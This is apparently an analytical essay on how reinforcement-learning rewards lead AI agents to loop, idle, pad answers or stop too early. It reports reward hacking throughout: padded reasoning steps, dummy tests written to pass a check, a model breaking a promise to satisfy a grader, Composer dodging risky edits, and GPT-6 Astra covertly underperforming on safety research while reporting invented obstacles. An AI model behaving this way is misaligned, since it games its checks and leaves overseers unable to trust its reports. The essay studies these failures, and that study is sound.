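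The spamming appeared in a different run, which rewarded only overlap with the correct answer. The agent issued many searches, often nearly identical, and accuracy did not improve. The reward included no bonus or penalty for searching. Searches occasionally helped, as in the chemistry experiment, but Verma gives no call counts for comparison. The run was also collapsing in other ways, and Verma stopped it at about step 600.

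Verma concludes that a penalty for tool calls prevents spamming. The direct test would be to remove that penalty and keep the other four parts of the reward. Verma started such a run but paused it at about step 250, too early for a result, and had not yet run the version without the penalty for duplicate searches. The evidence is that one agent searched too much when only its answer was rewarded. The missing tool-call penalty plausibly caused this, particularly given the chemistry result, but that has not been established.

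A grader can reward repetition that would otherwise earn no credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent can rerun the same test command to satisfy a judge that looks for repeated attempts at a fix.

### Padding an answer with rewarded steps

A model can repeat a reasoning step as easily as a tool call. The clearest measurements of this come from mathematics, where designers added a process reward for each step of a solution. A second model, called a process reward model, rated how likely each step was to be correct, and the designers summed these ratings during training.

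Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen2 model this way. On a question about a number sequence, it began with short steps such as "Understand pattern", which earned ratings of up to 0.98. It then kept adding steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The rating model gave these only 0.12 to 0.20, but they raised the total to 146.42. A correct answer earned 5 in their training runs, so about 42 of these steps, rated 0.12 each, would earn as much as solving the problem.

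The model solved 24.9% of problems on a competition mathematics test before training. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the summed ratings included, the score fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and then got worse.

A fixed penalty for each step did not reliably solve the problem. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps, and the padded versions could still receive more reward than the originals despite the penalty. As with the shop's time penalty, one large enough to stop the padding may also discourage useful work.

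Two methods, Clip and Delta, replaced the simple sum. Clip subtracts a threshold from each rating and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad steps lose points, so padding can never raise the total. Delta gives each step the difference between its rating and the next step's rating. The second-to-last step keeps its full rating, and the last step gets none because the final-answer check covers it.

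Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution have ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Under Delta, the four steps earn 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The total is 0.9, the rating of the first step, and it would still be 0.9 if the model inserted a hundred more steps after the first, because the middle terms cancel as in potential-based shaping. The total credit from any step before the last through the end equals that step's own rating, so the rewards still distinguish good steps from bad ones during training.

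With both methods together, the model solved 31.4% of the problems, far more than with the plain sum but less than one percentage point more than with no process reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists Clip and Delta as defences against gaming by repetition.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, scored a solution by its lowest-rated step instead of the sum of its step ratings. If the ratings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.3. Ten more steps rated 0.9 would raise the sum to 11.0 and leave the minimum at 0.3.

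In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, summing the step scores caused training to collapse at step 25. The rating model gave higher scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem, and the trained model learned to produce those without solving anything, though it did not literally repeat itself. By training step 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Scoring by the worst step kept training stable for more than 200 steps and produced an average of 49.3.

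Reward hacking returned at about step 270, when the model began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The rating model scored these highly because it could not detect that nothing would follow. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the training problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3.

Repetition returned in another run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process reward. At step 361, long and highly repetitive solutions began to appear among those the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions no reward helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

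Scoring by the worst step may suit long tasks, such as an agent's work on a software project, less well than these much shorter mathematical solutions. Steps after the worst one receive no process credit. An agent that breaks the shop's checkout and then repairs it would therefore earn no more process reward than one that leaves it broken, although a final check could still distinguish the two.

### Recognising a paid loop

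In a rewarded loop, the agent's credit grows with each repetition while the state of the task stays the same. The shop's record would show a credit of 0.1 awarded 19 times for the same test and no change to the tax code. Identical commands are not enough to identify a loop, because an agent that runs the same tests after each repair is testing changed code and getting new information.

When repeated calls simply carry no penalty, as in the chemistry experiment, the agent's credit levels off but it keeps making calls. Loops that neither earn nor protect anything are a separate matter, because the agent may just be stuck.

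If the loop disappears once repeats earn no more credit, the repeated credit probably caused it. This test works best with an agent retrained from scratch, because an agent that already loops may have stopped trying anything else, as in Wang's household experiment.

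## When does doing nothing pay, and when is an agent merely stuck?

An agent that rereads the same file until its time runs out may be protecting its score, or it may be stuck. The trajectory can look the same in both cases. A better reward would stop an agent that is protecting its score, but it probably wouldn't help one that is stuck.

An agent benefits from doing nothing if it scores higher than it would by attempting the task, given how often it succeeds. If attempting the task would score higher, the agent is merely stuck. In the shop, when a wrong repair lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, an agent with a 30% chance of success protects its score by idling. If a wrong repair doesn't lower the score, the same agent gives up reward by idling.

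The agent's history is a second clue. If idling became more common during training while the average reward rose, the reward probably reinforced it. An agent that idled just as much before training, or that scored worse as it idled more, is more likely to be stuck.

### Avoiding the penalty for mistakes

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. It worked out from a recording of a human player which numbers in the game's memory tended to rise, then searched for button presses that would raise them. In Tetris it stacked the blocks badly, and when it was about to lose, it paused the game and left it paused. It found this move by searching ahead, and had no training that could have made pausing more common. Pausing was still clearly better than playing on, which would have lost the game.

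Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a similar problem in its own model, Composer. The company trains Composer partly on live use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a cycle of about five hours, it turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model and releases the next version. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes to users' code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

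Jackson and colleagues say the incentive to hold back never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but the account doesn't describe the quirk or the new function.

A simple reward shows how such an incentive can arise and what it takes to reverse it. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user rejects costs 1, and a request that ends without an edit costs d. With a chance p that the user keeps the edit, the agent does better to edit when

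2p − 1 > −d, that is, when p > (1 − d) / 2.

If d is 0, the agent should not edit when its chance of success is below 50%. At d = 0.5, the threshold falls to 25%. At d = 1, the agent should always edit, even when it is almost certain to break something. The designer therefore has to decide how much caution they want.

A developer who checks only the quality of the edits can miss that an agent is skipping harder requests. Say Composer receives 100 requests. On 60 of them it has a 90% chance of making an edit that the user keeps, and on the other 40 it has a 40% chance. If it edits every time, users keep 70 of its 100 edits on average. If it edits only for the 60 easier requests, they keep 54. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 90%, but users get 16 fewer useful edits.

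Some clarifying questions are useful, and Cursor wanted Composer to keep asking them when a request was ambiguous. A question is progress if the answer makes a correct edit more likely. One way to check would be to compare requests that are equally clear but differ in difficulty. If the agent asks more questions about the harder ones, it is probably avoiding risk.

Composer also learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples containing such calls, so Composer received no negative reward for them. Training could have produced this behaviour without any plan, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as deliberate. Each penalised failure makes valid attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, invalid calls can then become more likely, even though the discarded examples themselves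 don't change the model. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In both cases, the behaviour emerged in training and holding back scored better than a likely failure, so the reward explains it much better than confusion does. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users notice when a model isn't helping. Users may be less likely to notice idling than bad code, since a clarifying question looks reasonable to the person who receives it.

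### Passing without touching the task

The software company Sierra created tau-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change records. The check compares the final database with the expected one, and for some tasks it also looks for certain text in the agent's replies. The agent should refuse some requests, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. For those requests, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent can also produce by doing nothing.

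Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this with a scripted agent that returned immediately. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scripted agent also looked perfectly reliable on one of the benchmark's scores, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in every one of k attempts, because its 38% stays the same however large k is.

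Zhu and colleagues found a similar flaw in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. For tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", the language model that judged the answers accepted an empty reply.

These results show that idling would be rewarded, but not that any agent has learned to idle, because the scripted agent was not trained. An agent trained on such tasks would score higher by doing nothing whenever that was more likely to pass than working on the request. If it couldn't tell the airline requests apart, it would score higher by idling on all of them until its success rate from working on them rose above 38%.

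It is unclear whether later repairs removed the flaw. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces a new version with fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. It mentions corrected expected actions, fewer ambiguities and tighter evaluation criteria, but not agents that pass by doing nothing. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that doing nothing passes 24 airline tasks. They call the benchmark τ²-bench, but they probably used the repaired tasks, because their material includes the banking documents that Sierra introduced with the new version.

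*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes checks for agent tasks and guards against this flaw. The system tries each new check on a result that is certainly wrong, such as the starting state, and rewrites the check if that result passes. The same precaution would help in the shop, where the untouched code already passes the older tests. A final check made up only of those tests would give full reward for submitting the code unchanged, and a single run with an agent that does nothing would reveal the mistake.

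A refusal is harder to check, because the starting state is also the correct final state. The check has to use the conversation, for instance to confirm that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why it couldn't give a refund. But conversations are easier to fake than database changes, so Zhang and colleagues check the database wherever they can and use the conversation only for what the database can't show.

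### Earning by taking up time

Idling can also increase an agent's reward when each extra step adds to the total. This happened with the one-legged robot of Kostrikov and colleagues and with the mathematics model of Gao and colleagues, which padded its solutions. The mathematics model didn't act in an environment, but a process reward that is positive even for useless steps would give an agent the same incentive to keep taking them.

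Whether an agent gains more by doing nothing than by acting has to be judged by the numbers that drive training. In Wang's household tasks, some agents settled for predictable surroundings. GRPO scored them above the others in failed groups, which was enough for the behaviour to take over. Judged by total reward, these agents look stuck, because success earned far more.

### Repetition that earns nothing

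Many loops earn no reward under any of these rules. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied why agents fail on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They had a language model sort the failed attempts by fixed criteria. An attempt counted as stuck midway if it ended in a run of identical actions or kept cycling through a short sequence of actions and pages. In a small validation set, the model's labels matched human labels for all ten stuck attempts.

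Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48.4% of its attempts, which is about 64% of those that failed. It ended only 9.5% of all attempts with a wrong result.

The benchmark gave 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so looping until the limit earned the same as a wrong answer, and less on average than a guess with any chance of being right. The researchers used Gemini as Google supplied it, which means it couldn't have learned to loop from the benchmark's score. A habit from its earlier training could still have contributed.

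Another result points towards poor planning. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with a checklist of subgoals and reviewed which ones it had completed as it went. With this checklist, it got stuck in 39.9% of attempts, although the reward had not changed.

The other result comes from Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, which got stuck in about 33% of attempts after learning from demonstrations. After reinforcement learning with additional milestone rewards, that fell to about 21%, while its success rate rose from 30.9% to 43.0%. This suggests that looping was not a good way to earn reward, since training should otherwise have made it more common. Attempts that ended with a wrong result did become more common, rising to about 31%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues explain this as a side effect of rewarding successful endings, which taught agents to end attempts without being confident of the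 result.

An agent that never submits can lose as much reward as one that loops. The agents in *SWE-Master* that kept testing their work until time ran out received a reward of 0.

An agent can also repeat an action because it misreads the current state of the task. The Cursor forum thread *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly* describes this in a later version of Composer. Cursor confirmed the user's report from the logs and replied that the model kept trying to apply its edits because it failed to detect that they had already gone through. The company had seen similar loops with other models.

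From the outside, this looks just like the shop agent breaking and repairing a test to collect the credit again. Cursor didn't suggest in its explanation that the repetition earned reward, but it also didn't say how training scored it. Researchers could check directly by showing the agent the file's current contents after every edit. If the agent was merely confused, it should then stop, but it would have no reason to if it had learned to collect credit.

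The 877 identical tool calls in the data from Desai and colleagues could have come from an agent that was stuck or from one that benefited from making no progress, so the number of repetitions isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Repetition that training produces

Training sometimes produces repetition that is not a good way to earn reward. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on three simple games and a simulated online shop. In some of the games, the models improved and then collapsed. Their reasoning was varied early in training, but later they kept repeating the same phrases. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the Echo Trap.

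In the Echo Trap, an agent repeats itself across attempts, but it doesn't have to repeat an action within one. *RAGEN* describes the trap using a game in which each attempt is a single choice between two options. One always gives a reward of 0.15, and the other gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The agent's reasoning still shrank to a template, even though it couldn't loop within an attempt.

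A drop in the spread of rewards was often an early warning sign that scores would fall. In one run of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, the spread dropped sharply at about training step 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until about step 90. In the game with two options, the spread reached its lowest point at about step 70, while the average reward was still rising towards a peak at step 120.

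The two clues conflict in the Echo Trap. The repetition grew during training, and *RAGEN* suggests that training amplified reasoning shortcuts that had earned reward early on. But the average reward later fell, so the repeated templates did not score better than the varied reasoning they replaced. The Echo Trap is therefore better described as a failure of training than as idling for reward.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, offer an explanation for this kind of collapse. Each training update has a part that comes from the reward and a part that keeps the model close to its starting point and its output varied. The strength of the reward part is limited by how much the rewards for attempts at the same task differ:

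strength of the reward part ≤ C × √Var(R),

where Var(R) is the variance of those rewards and C is a constant. When all attempts earn nearly the same, the reward part almost disappears, while the other part stays about as strong as before. That other part takes no account of what the task is. Over many updates, the model's reasoning drifts towards text that would fit any task.

Developers often monitor entropy, which measures how much a model's output varies on a given task, but entropy can stay high even when the reasoning ignores the task. *RAGEN-2* instead measures how well a piece of reasoning identifies the task it came from. With 64 tasks, reasoning that has become a template can be matched to the right task about 1.6% of the time, no better than chance. One measure of this kind had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

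Both papers reduce the problem by training mainly on tasks where the rewards differ most between attempts. In one set of Frozen Lake runs, dropping the quarter of attempts with the least variation extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and dropping half prevented the collapse.

This remedy can't show whether the reward caused the repetition, because leaving out groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse in Wang's household tasks, where the prediction reward was the cause. A more informative test is to change the reward for the behaviour, as Cursor did with broken tool calls, and see whether the behaviour becomes less common.

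## Why do agents declare a task finished too early?

In one project, Desai and colleagues had an agent build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 working through the company's coding tool Claude Code, could run about 780 tests itself. The final check added hidden tests and gave credit only if every test passed. Near the end of its time, after its test results showed 778 of 780 passing, the agent submitted its work as final and scored zero.

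The agent had seen the two failures, so it can't have believed that the compiler passed every test. Fixing them might not have been enough, because the compiler could still have failed the hidden tests, but stopping without fixing them guaranteed a score of zero.

An agent might declare a task finished too early because the remaining work would take more effort than the likely reward justifies, or because it guesses that the grader won't check much. It might have set itself an easy test and passed it. It might also think the rest is impossible, lose track of the requirements during a long attempt, or overrate what it has done. A better reward would help only with the causes that involve the score.

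### When the last part of the work isn't worth its cost

The benchmark gave the compiler agent no reason to stop. It had no penalty for time used, and an attempt with two failures scored zero, the same as one with two hundred. Running out of time would probably have done little harm either, since the final check still graded an attempt at another project that the time limit had cut off. The main risk would have been getting cut off halfway through an edit, which the agent couldn't plan around because Desai and colleagues don't tell agents how long they have.

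Earlier training under a different scoring rule could still have produced the habit. If an agent's reward is the share of tests it passes, then passing 778 out of 780 gives 0.997, and fixing the last two adds less than 0.003. The last failures are often the hardest to fix, so even a very small time penalty would make stopping the better choice, as it sometimes was in the online shop. An agent that learned this could keep stopping at 99.7% under a rule that gives no reward for that result.

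This is only a possible explanation for the compiler case. Researchers could test it by restarting the agent from the point where it stopped, once with the original instructions and once with a reminder that a single failure means a score of zero. If it kept working only after the reminder, it had probably assumed the grader would accept a nearly complete compiler.

### Guessing what the grader will check

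Yuqian Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that reasoned in writing about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and declared the task done as soon as those passed. They didn't test unusual cases, and their code didn't meet the real requirement. Fu saw this while training and evaluating large coding agents and found that it tended to get worse in more capable models, but gives no figures.

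Fu traces the behaviour to reward-seeking, the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because, when the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that works for the grader's approval behaves just like one that works for the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by changing what models believed about the grader.

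They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of building a list in Python and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The documents cover only what the grader and the users prefer, not how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do coding tasks whose instructions mention neither preference. If A and B are the two styles, the measure is

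gap = (share of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (share of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A).

The gap ranges from 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader to −100 for one that always follows users. It is essential to give users the opposite preference, because a model that learns only that the grader prefers A may conclude that users prefer A too, and adopt it for their sake.

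Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to that model's weak training.

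Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more, whether invented documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The model's choices between those other parties changed much less, which suggests that training hadn't just made it more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

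Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
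|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reward-seeking also rose when a model had been trained to reward hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. In the list-building experiment, this version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same comparison for Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller rise, from 2 to 15 points.

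None of these experiments measured when a model stops working, but they suggest that reward-seeking alone doesn't lead to early stopping, since the late version of o3 broke its promise to finish the task. A model that follows the grader should stop early only if it also expects a shallow check. Researchers could test this with the same method. They would teach one copy of a model that graders run a few basic tests and another copy that graders run thousands of hidden tests, while teaching both that users want complete work. They could then compare how soon each copy declares a long task finished.

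The agent must also suspect that something is grading it. Fu recounts a case recorded by Cursor, the company behind Composer. An agent failed to reproduce a reported bug because its copy of the software already contained the fix. The agent inferred that it was probably in an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

It is less clear how common such suspicions are on long coding tasks. Fu cites OpenAI research in which training a model only for capabilities raised how often it mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, which are more similar to long coding tasks. That weakens Fu's explanation, although a model can act on a suspicion without stating it.

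### Catering to a grader without cheating

Fu argues that stopping at a guessed standard is not reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole and only does as much as it thinks the grader will demand. It doesn't rewrite tests so that they pass, copy expected answers into its code or interfere with the reward function. Monitors that look for cheating therefore don't flag it.

The argument draws on Højmark and colleagues' distinction between reward-seeking, a general tendency, and reward hacking, a strategy for getting a high score. A shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explains that neither implies the other. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests without ever reasoning about a grader, or it may reason about the grader constantly and still do honest work.

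But an agent can also stop early because it is seeking reward. Stopping early is reward hacking in the broad sense if it earns a high score for unfinished work, because the agent is then using the score, not the task, to decide when the work is done. Some definitions require a loophole, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) counts any high reward that an agent gets in a way the designer would not want if they understood it, even if the agent doesn't tamper with the grader.

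An agent that stops after passing a few basic tests gets full reward for partial work if it guessed correctly that the grader runs only those tests, but it loses reward if the grader is stricter. The compiler agent's early stop earned nothing, so in that attempt it was simply a failure. It would be a product of reward hacking only if similar stops had scored well in training.

### Passing an easy test of its own

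The best evidence that training can teach a model to set itself easy tests comes from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. The model first wrote ten tests for each problem. A fixed copy of Gemini rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The model then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests it passed.

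One problem was to decide whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use triangles that do, the tests get full marks for correctness, even though a program that answers "True" without checking the sides would pass them all.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned shortcuts like this one and earned high reward in training, but its programs did badly on held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues compared this with MONA, a method in which the model learns each step only from that step's own reward, so the program's score doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests. Under MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on the held-out tests.

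The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method and kept the rewards the same, so the comparison is much better evidence of a cause than a single trajectory. The model learned to write easy tests only when doing so made the next step more rewarding.

The reward also subtracted 0.002 for each character of the program, which made the shortcut more attractive. Typical programs lost between 0.2 and 1. A proper 300-character solution that passed all the tests would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for that step, while a 50-character stub that passed them would earn 0.9. Even a model that could solve the problem would earn more by making the tests easy enough for the stub to pass. Both methods included this penalty, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

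Gemini was already good at the kind of problem used in the experiment, so Farquhar and colleagues made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe that this affected what the model tried in training. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to the shortcut, but MONA taught the model nothing new.

MONA doesn't prevent every kind of cheating on self-written tests. The model could still copy each test's expected answer into the program, because that takes only one step.

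The experiment also didn't test the decision to stop, since every attempt ended once the model had written its program. Fu extends the result to long tasks, where an agent may treat passing its own easy test as a sign that it has finished. The behaviour Fu saw in coding agents fits this explanation, but Fu doesn't report a comparison that isolates the cause.

An agent can also write an inadequate test by mistake. In another of Desai and colleagues' projects, Claude Opus 4.7 had to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. It wrote its own test loop, saw 34,212 passes and no failures, and submitted the work with full confidence. The official check also included faulty programs that the interpreter was supposed to reject, but the agent's loop had accepted them. Desai and colleagues classify this as poor self-verification, although it was also a premature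 stop.

Nothing in that attempt suggests that the agent made its tests easy on purpose or that training had rewarded it for doing so. If training does reward easy tests, the agent's tests should cover less of the problem as training continues, provided they affect the reward. If the agent lacks skill, some of its tests should also be too strict, like those in *SWE-Master*.

### Impossible tasks, long attempts and overconfidence

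An agent may also give up because it thinks it can't do the rest of the task. One of Desai and colleagues' projects was to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many computers, in the language Rust. After about 25 steps, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concluded that an honest attempt was infeasible. It wrote a script to empty the existing tests and add 3,005 dummy ones, just above the 3,000 passes the check required, instead of reporting that it couldn't do the task. The check detected the script and gave the attempt zero.

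The agent may have been right that it couldn't finish. A human-written solution shows that the project is possible, but that solution has about 216,000 lines of code. Desai and colleagues estimate that experts would need 40 to 400 hours for the projects in their benchmark, while agents get two to ten hours. To show that an agent gave up too soon, researchers would need another attempt that succeeded within the same limits. If the agent stops and honestly reports that it can't finish, it hasn't gamed the score, even if it could have finished.

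Long tasks can also lead agents to stop early, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The software that runs the agent may therefore replace earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. If the summary omits a requirement, the agent may think it has finished when it hasn't. With Terminus 2, one of the programs that Desai and colleagues used to run agents, none of the 71 attempts with such summaries passed, compared with 8.9% of those without.

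This doesn't show that the summaries caused the failures, because harder tasks may need more text and therefore more summaries. It is also weak evidence about early stopping, because agents using Terminus 2 were more often stuck than too quick to finish. In one audit, Terminus 2 accounted for 63 of the 83 attempts that ran out of time, and 32% of its tool calls repeated an earlier call in the same attempt.

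Overconfidence is common but doesn't explain much by itself. Desai and colleagues found weaknesses in the agent's own testing in 524 of 526 failed attempts, including attempts that continued until time ran out. Because these weaknesses appeared in nearly every failed attempt, they can't explain why some agents stop and others continue. In the compiler case, the agent stopped even though its tests had correctly shown two failures.

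### Laziness and ethical doubt

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, calls this kind of behaviour "agentic laziness". In the passage that Fu quotes, the term covers stopping too soon, giving incomplete answers and cutting corners. It doesn't identify a cause, so it could apply to an agent that expects its work to be checked poorly or to an overconfident one.

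The card for the later Claude Opus 4.8 reports perfect scores on tests for a related problem, in which a model skips thinking it could have done, for instance by passing along flawed results without questioning them. Abandoning a long task is a different problem, so the scores don't show whether early stopping has become less common.

Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* that the model showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness" and was better at completing tasks. But it was worse at staying within the limits users had set and less reliable in explaining what it had done, and OpenAI cancelled its release. Training an agent to push through obstacles may make it less likely to stop when it should.

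The next release, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If an agent does this when it stops early, users will find it harder to tell that the work is incomplete.

An agent may also do less work on a task because of the task's purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. Someone reading its reports could conclude that it honestly believed the task was impossible.

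The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI tested its models on two versions of each coding task. The versions had the same technical content and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research to improve AI capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

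The two versions required the same work, so effort and difficulty can't explain the gap. OpenAI removed attempts from the comparison in stages and found that the gap was strongly associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning.

| Attempts included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 points |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 points |
| Also excluding explicit decisions to withhold help secretly | 4.7 points |
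| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row excludes attempts based on what the model wrote during them, so it doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. But telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which also points to caution as a cause. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, who describes the findings for OpenAI and suggests that the model considered the tasks questionable but didn't want to refuse openly. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct safety research.

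Astra left about 84% of the items incomplete even in the capabilities version, so ethical doubt explains only a small part of the unfinished work. Reward may also have contributed to the gap, which grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training gave higher scores for secretly withholding help than for refusing or doing the full task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the behaviour. If it did, the model may have first held back because of its doubts, and the reward may then have reinforced holding back.

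## How can the decision to stop be rewarded?

An agent that submits its work too early and one that never submits it need opposite corrections, so correcting one fault can cause the other. The way an attempt ends affects the reward even if the designer wrote no rule about it. For example, if only submitted work is rewarded, an agent that reaches the step limit without submitting gets no reward for anything it has done.

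### Grading work the agent never submitted

This happened to the agents in *SWE-Master* that kept testing their repairs. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of steps, time or text before the agent submitted, and all of them earned 0. The researchers tested the code these attempts left behind and found that 24.3% of them had fixed the bug, so about one in twenty of all attempts produced a correct repair but earned no reward. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed.

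The reward gave these agents no reason to withhold a repair, but training could still discourage the work behind a correct repair that was never submitted. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, one submits a correct repair, one has a correct repair but runs out of steps before submitting it, and two submit wrong repairs. *SWE-Master* compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other three. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first attempt has an advantage of 1 and the others have −0.33 each. Training then discourages the steps that led to the unsubmitted correct repair as strongly as those that led to the wrong ones.

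The researchers changed the training program so that it submits the current state of the code when an attempt runs out. Let V be 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = V if the agent submits the work itself,

R = αV if the attempt runs out of steps, time or text,

with α = 0.5. In the example, the rewards become 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 0.83, 0.17, −0.5 and −0.5. Training now mildly encourages the unsubmitted correct repair. If the other three attempts had all submitted correct repairs, its advantage would be −0.5, so the agent would still learn to submit.

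*SWE-Master* compared this reward with a method from DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent. That method gives unfinished attempts a reward of 0 and leaves them out of the training update. The average reward kept falling under DeepSWE's method until training collapsed, whereas it rose steadily and attempts became longer with automatic submission and half reward.

*SWE-Master* attributes the difference from DeepSWE's good results to the starting point, because DeepSWE trained from scratch on easier tasks while SWE-Master began with an agent that had learned from long expert examples. Leaving out unfinished attempts may also have done harm by itself, since the agent is then never penalized for running out of time. Composer's invalid tool calls spread under a similar rule. The comparison tests automatic submission and the half reward together, and the experiments used only α = 0.5, so they don't show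 whether the discount is necessary.

### What the half reward encourages

Let p be the chance that the agent's repair is correct now, and q the chance that it will be correct when the steps run out. Submitting now earns p on average, and waiting for the cutoff earns 0.5q. Waiting is better only if q is more than twice p, which is impossible once p is above 0.5.

But the agent can also earn the full q by working until just before the cutoff and then submitting. The discount applies only when the agent fails to submit, so the best policy uses almost the whole budget as long as further work is more likely to improve the repair than to break it.

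An agent can time its submission this way only if it knows when the budget ends. In *SWE-Master*, a notice after every step gives the current step number, the maximum and the number remaining. The researchers added it to encourage planning and earlier solutions, but it also lets the agent work out how long it can safely wait. Waiting still carries some risk because the notice doesn't cover the limits on time and text. If the chance of an unexpected cutoff is 40%, the expected reward for continuing is 0.6q + 0.4 × 0.5q = 0.8q, so continuing is worthwhile only if q exceeds 1.25p.

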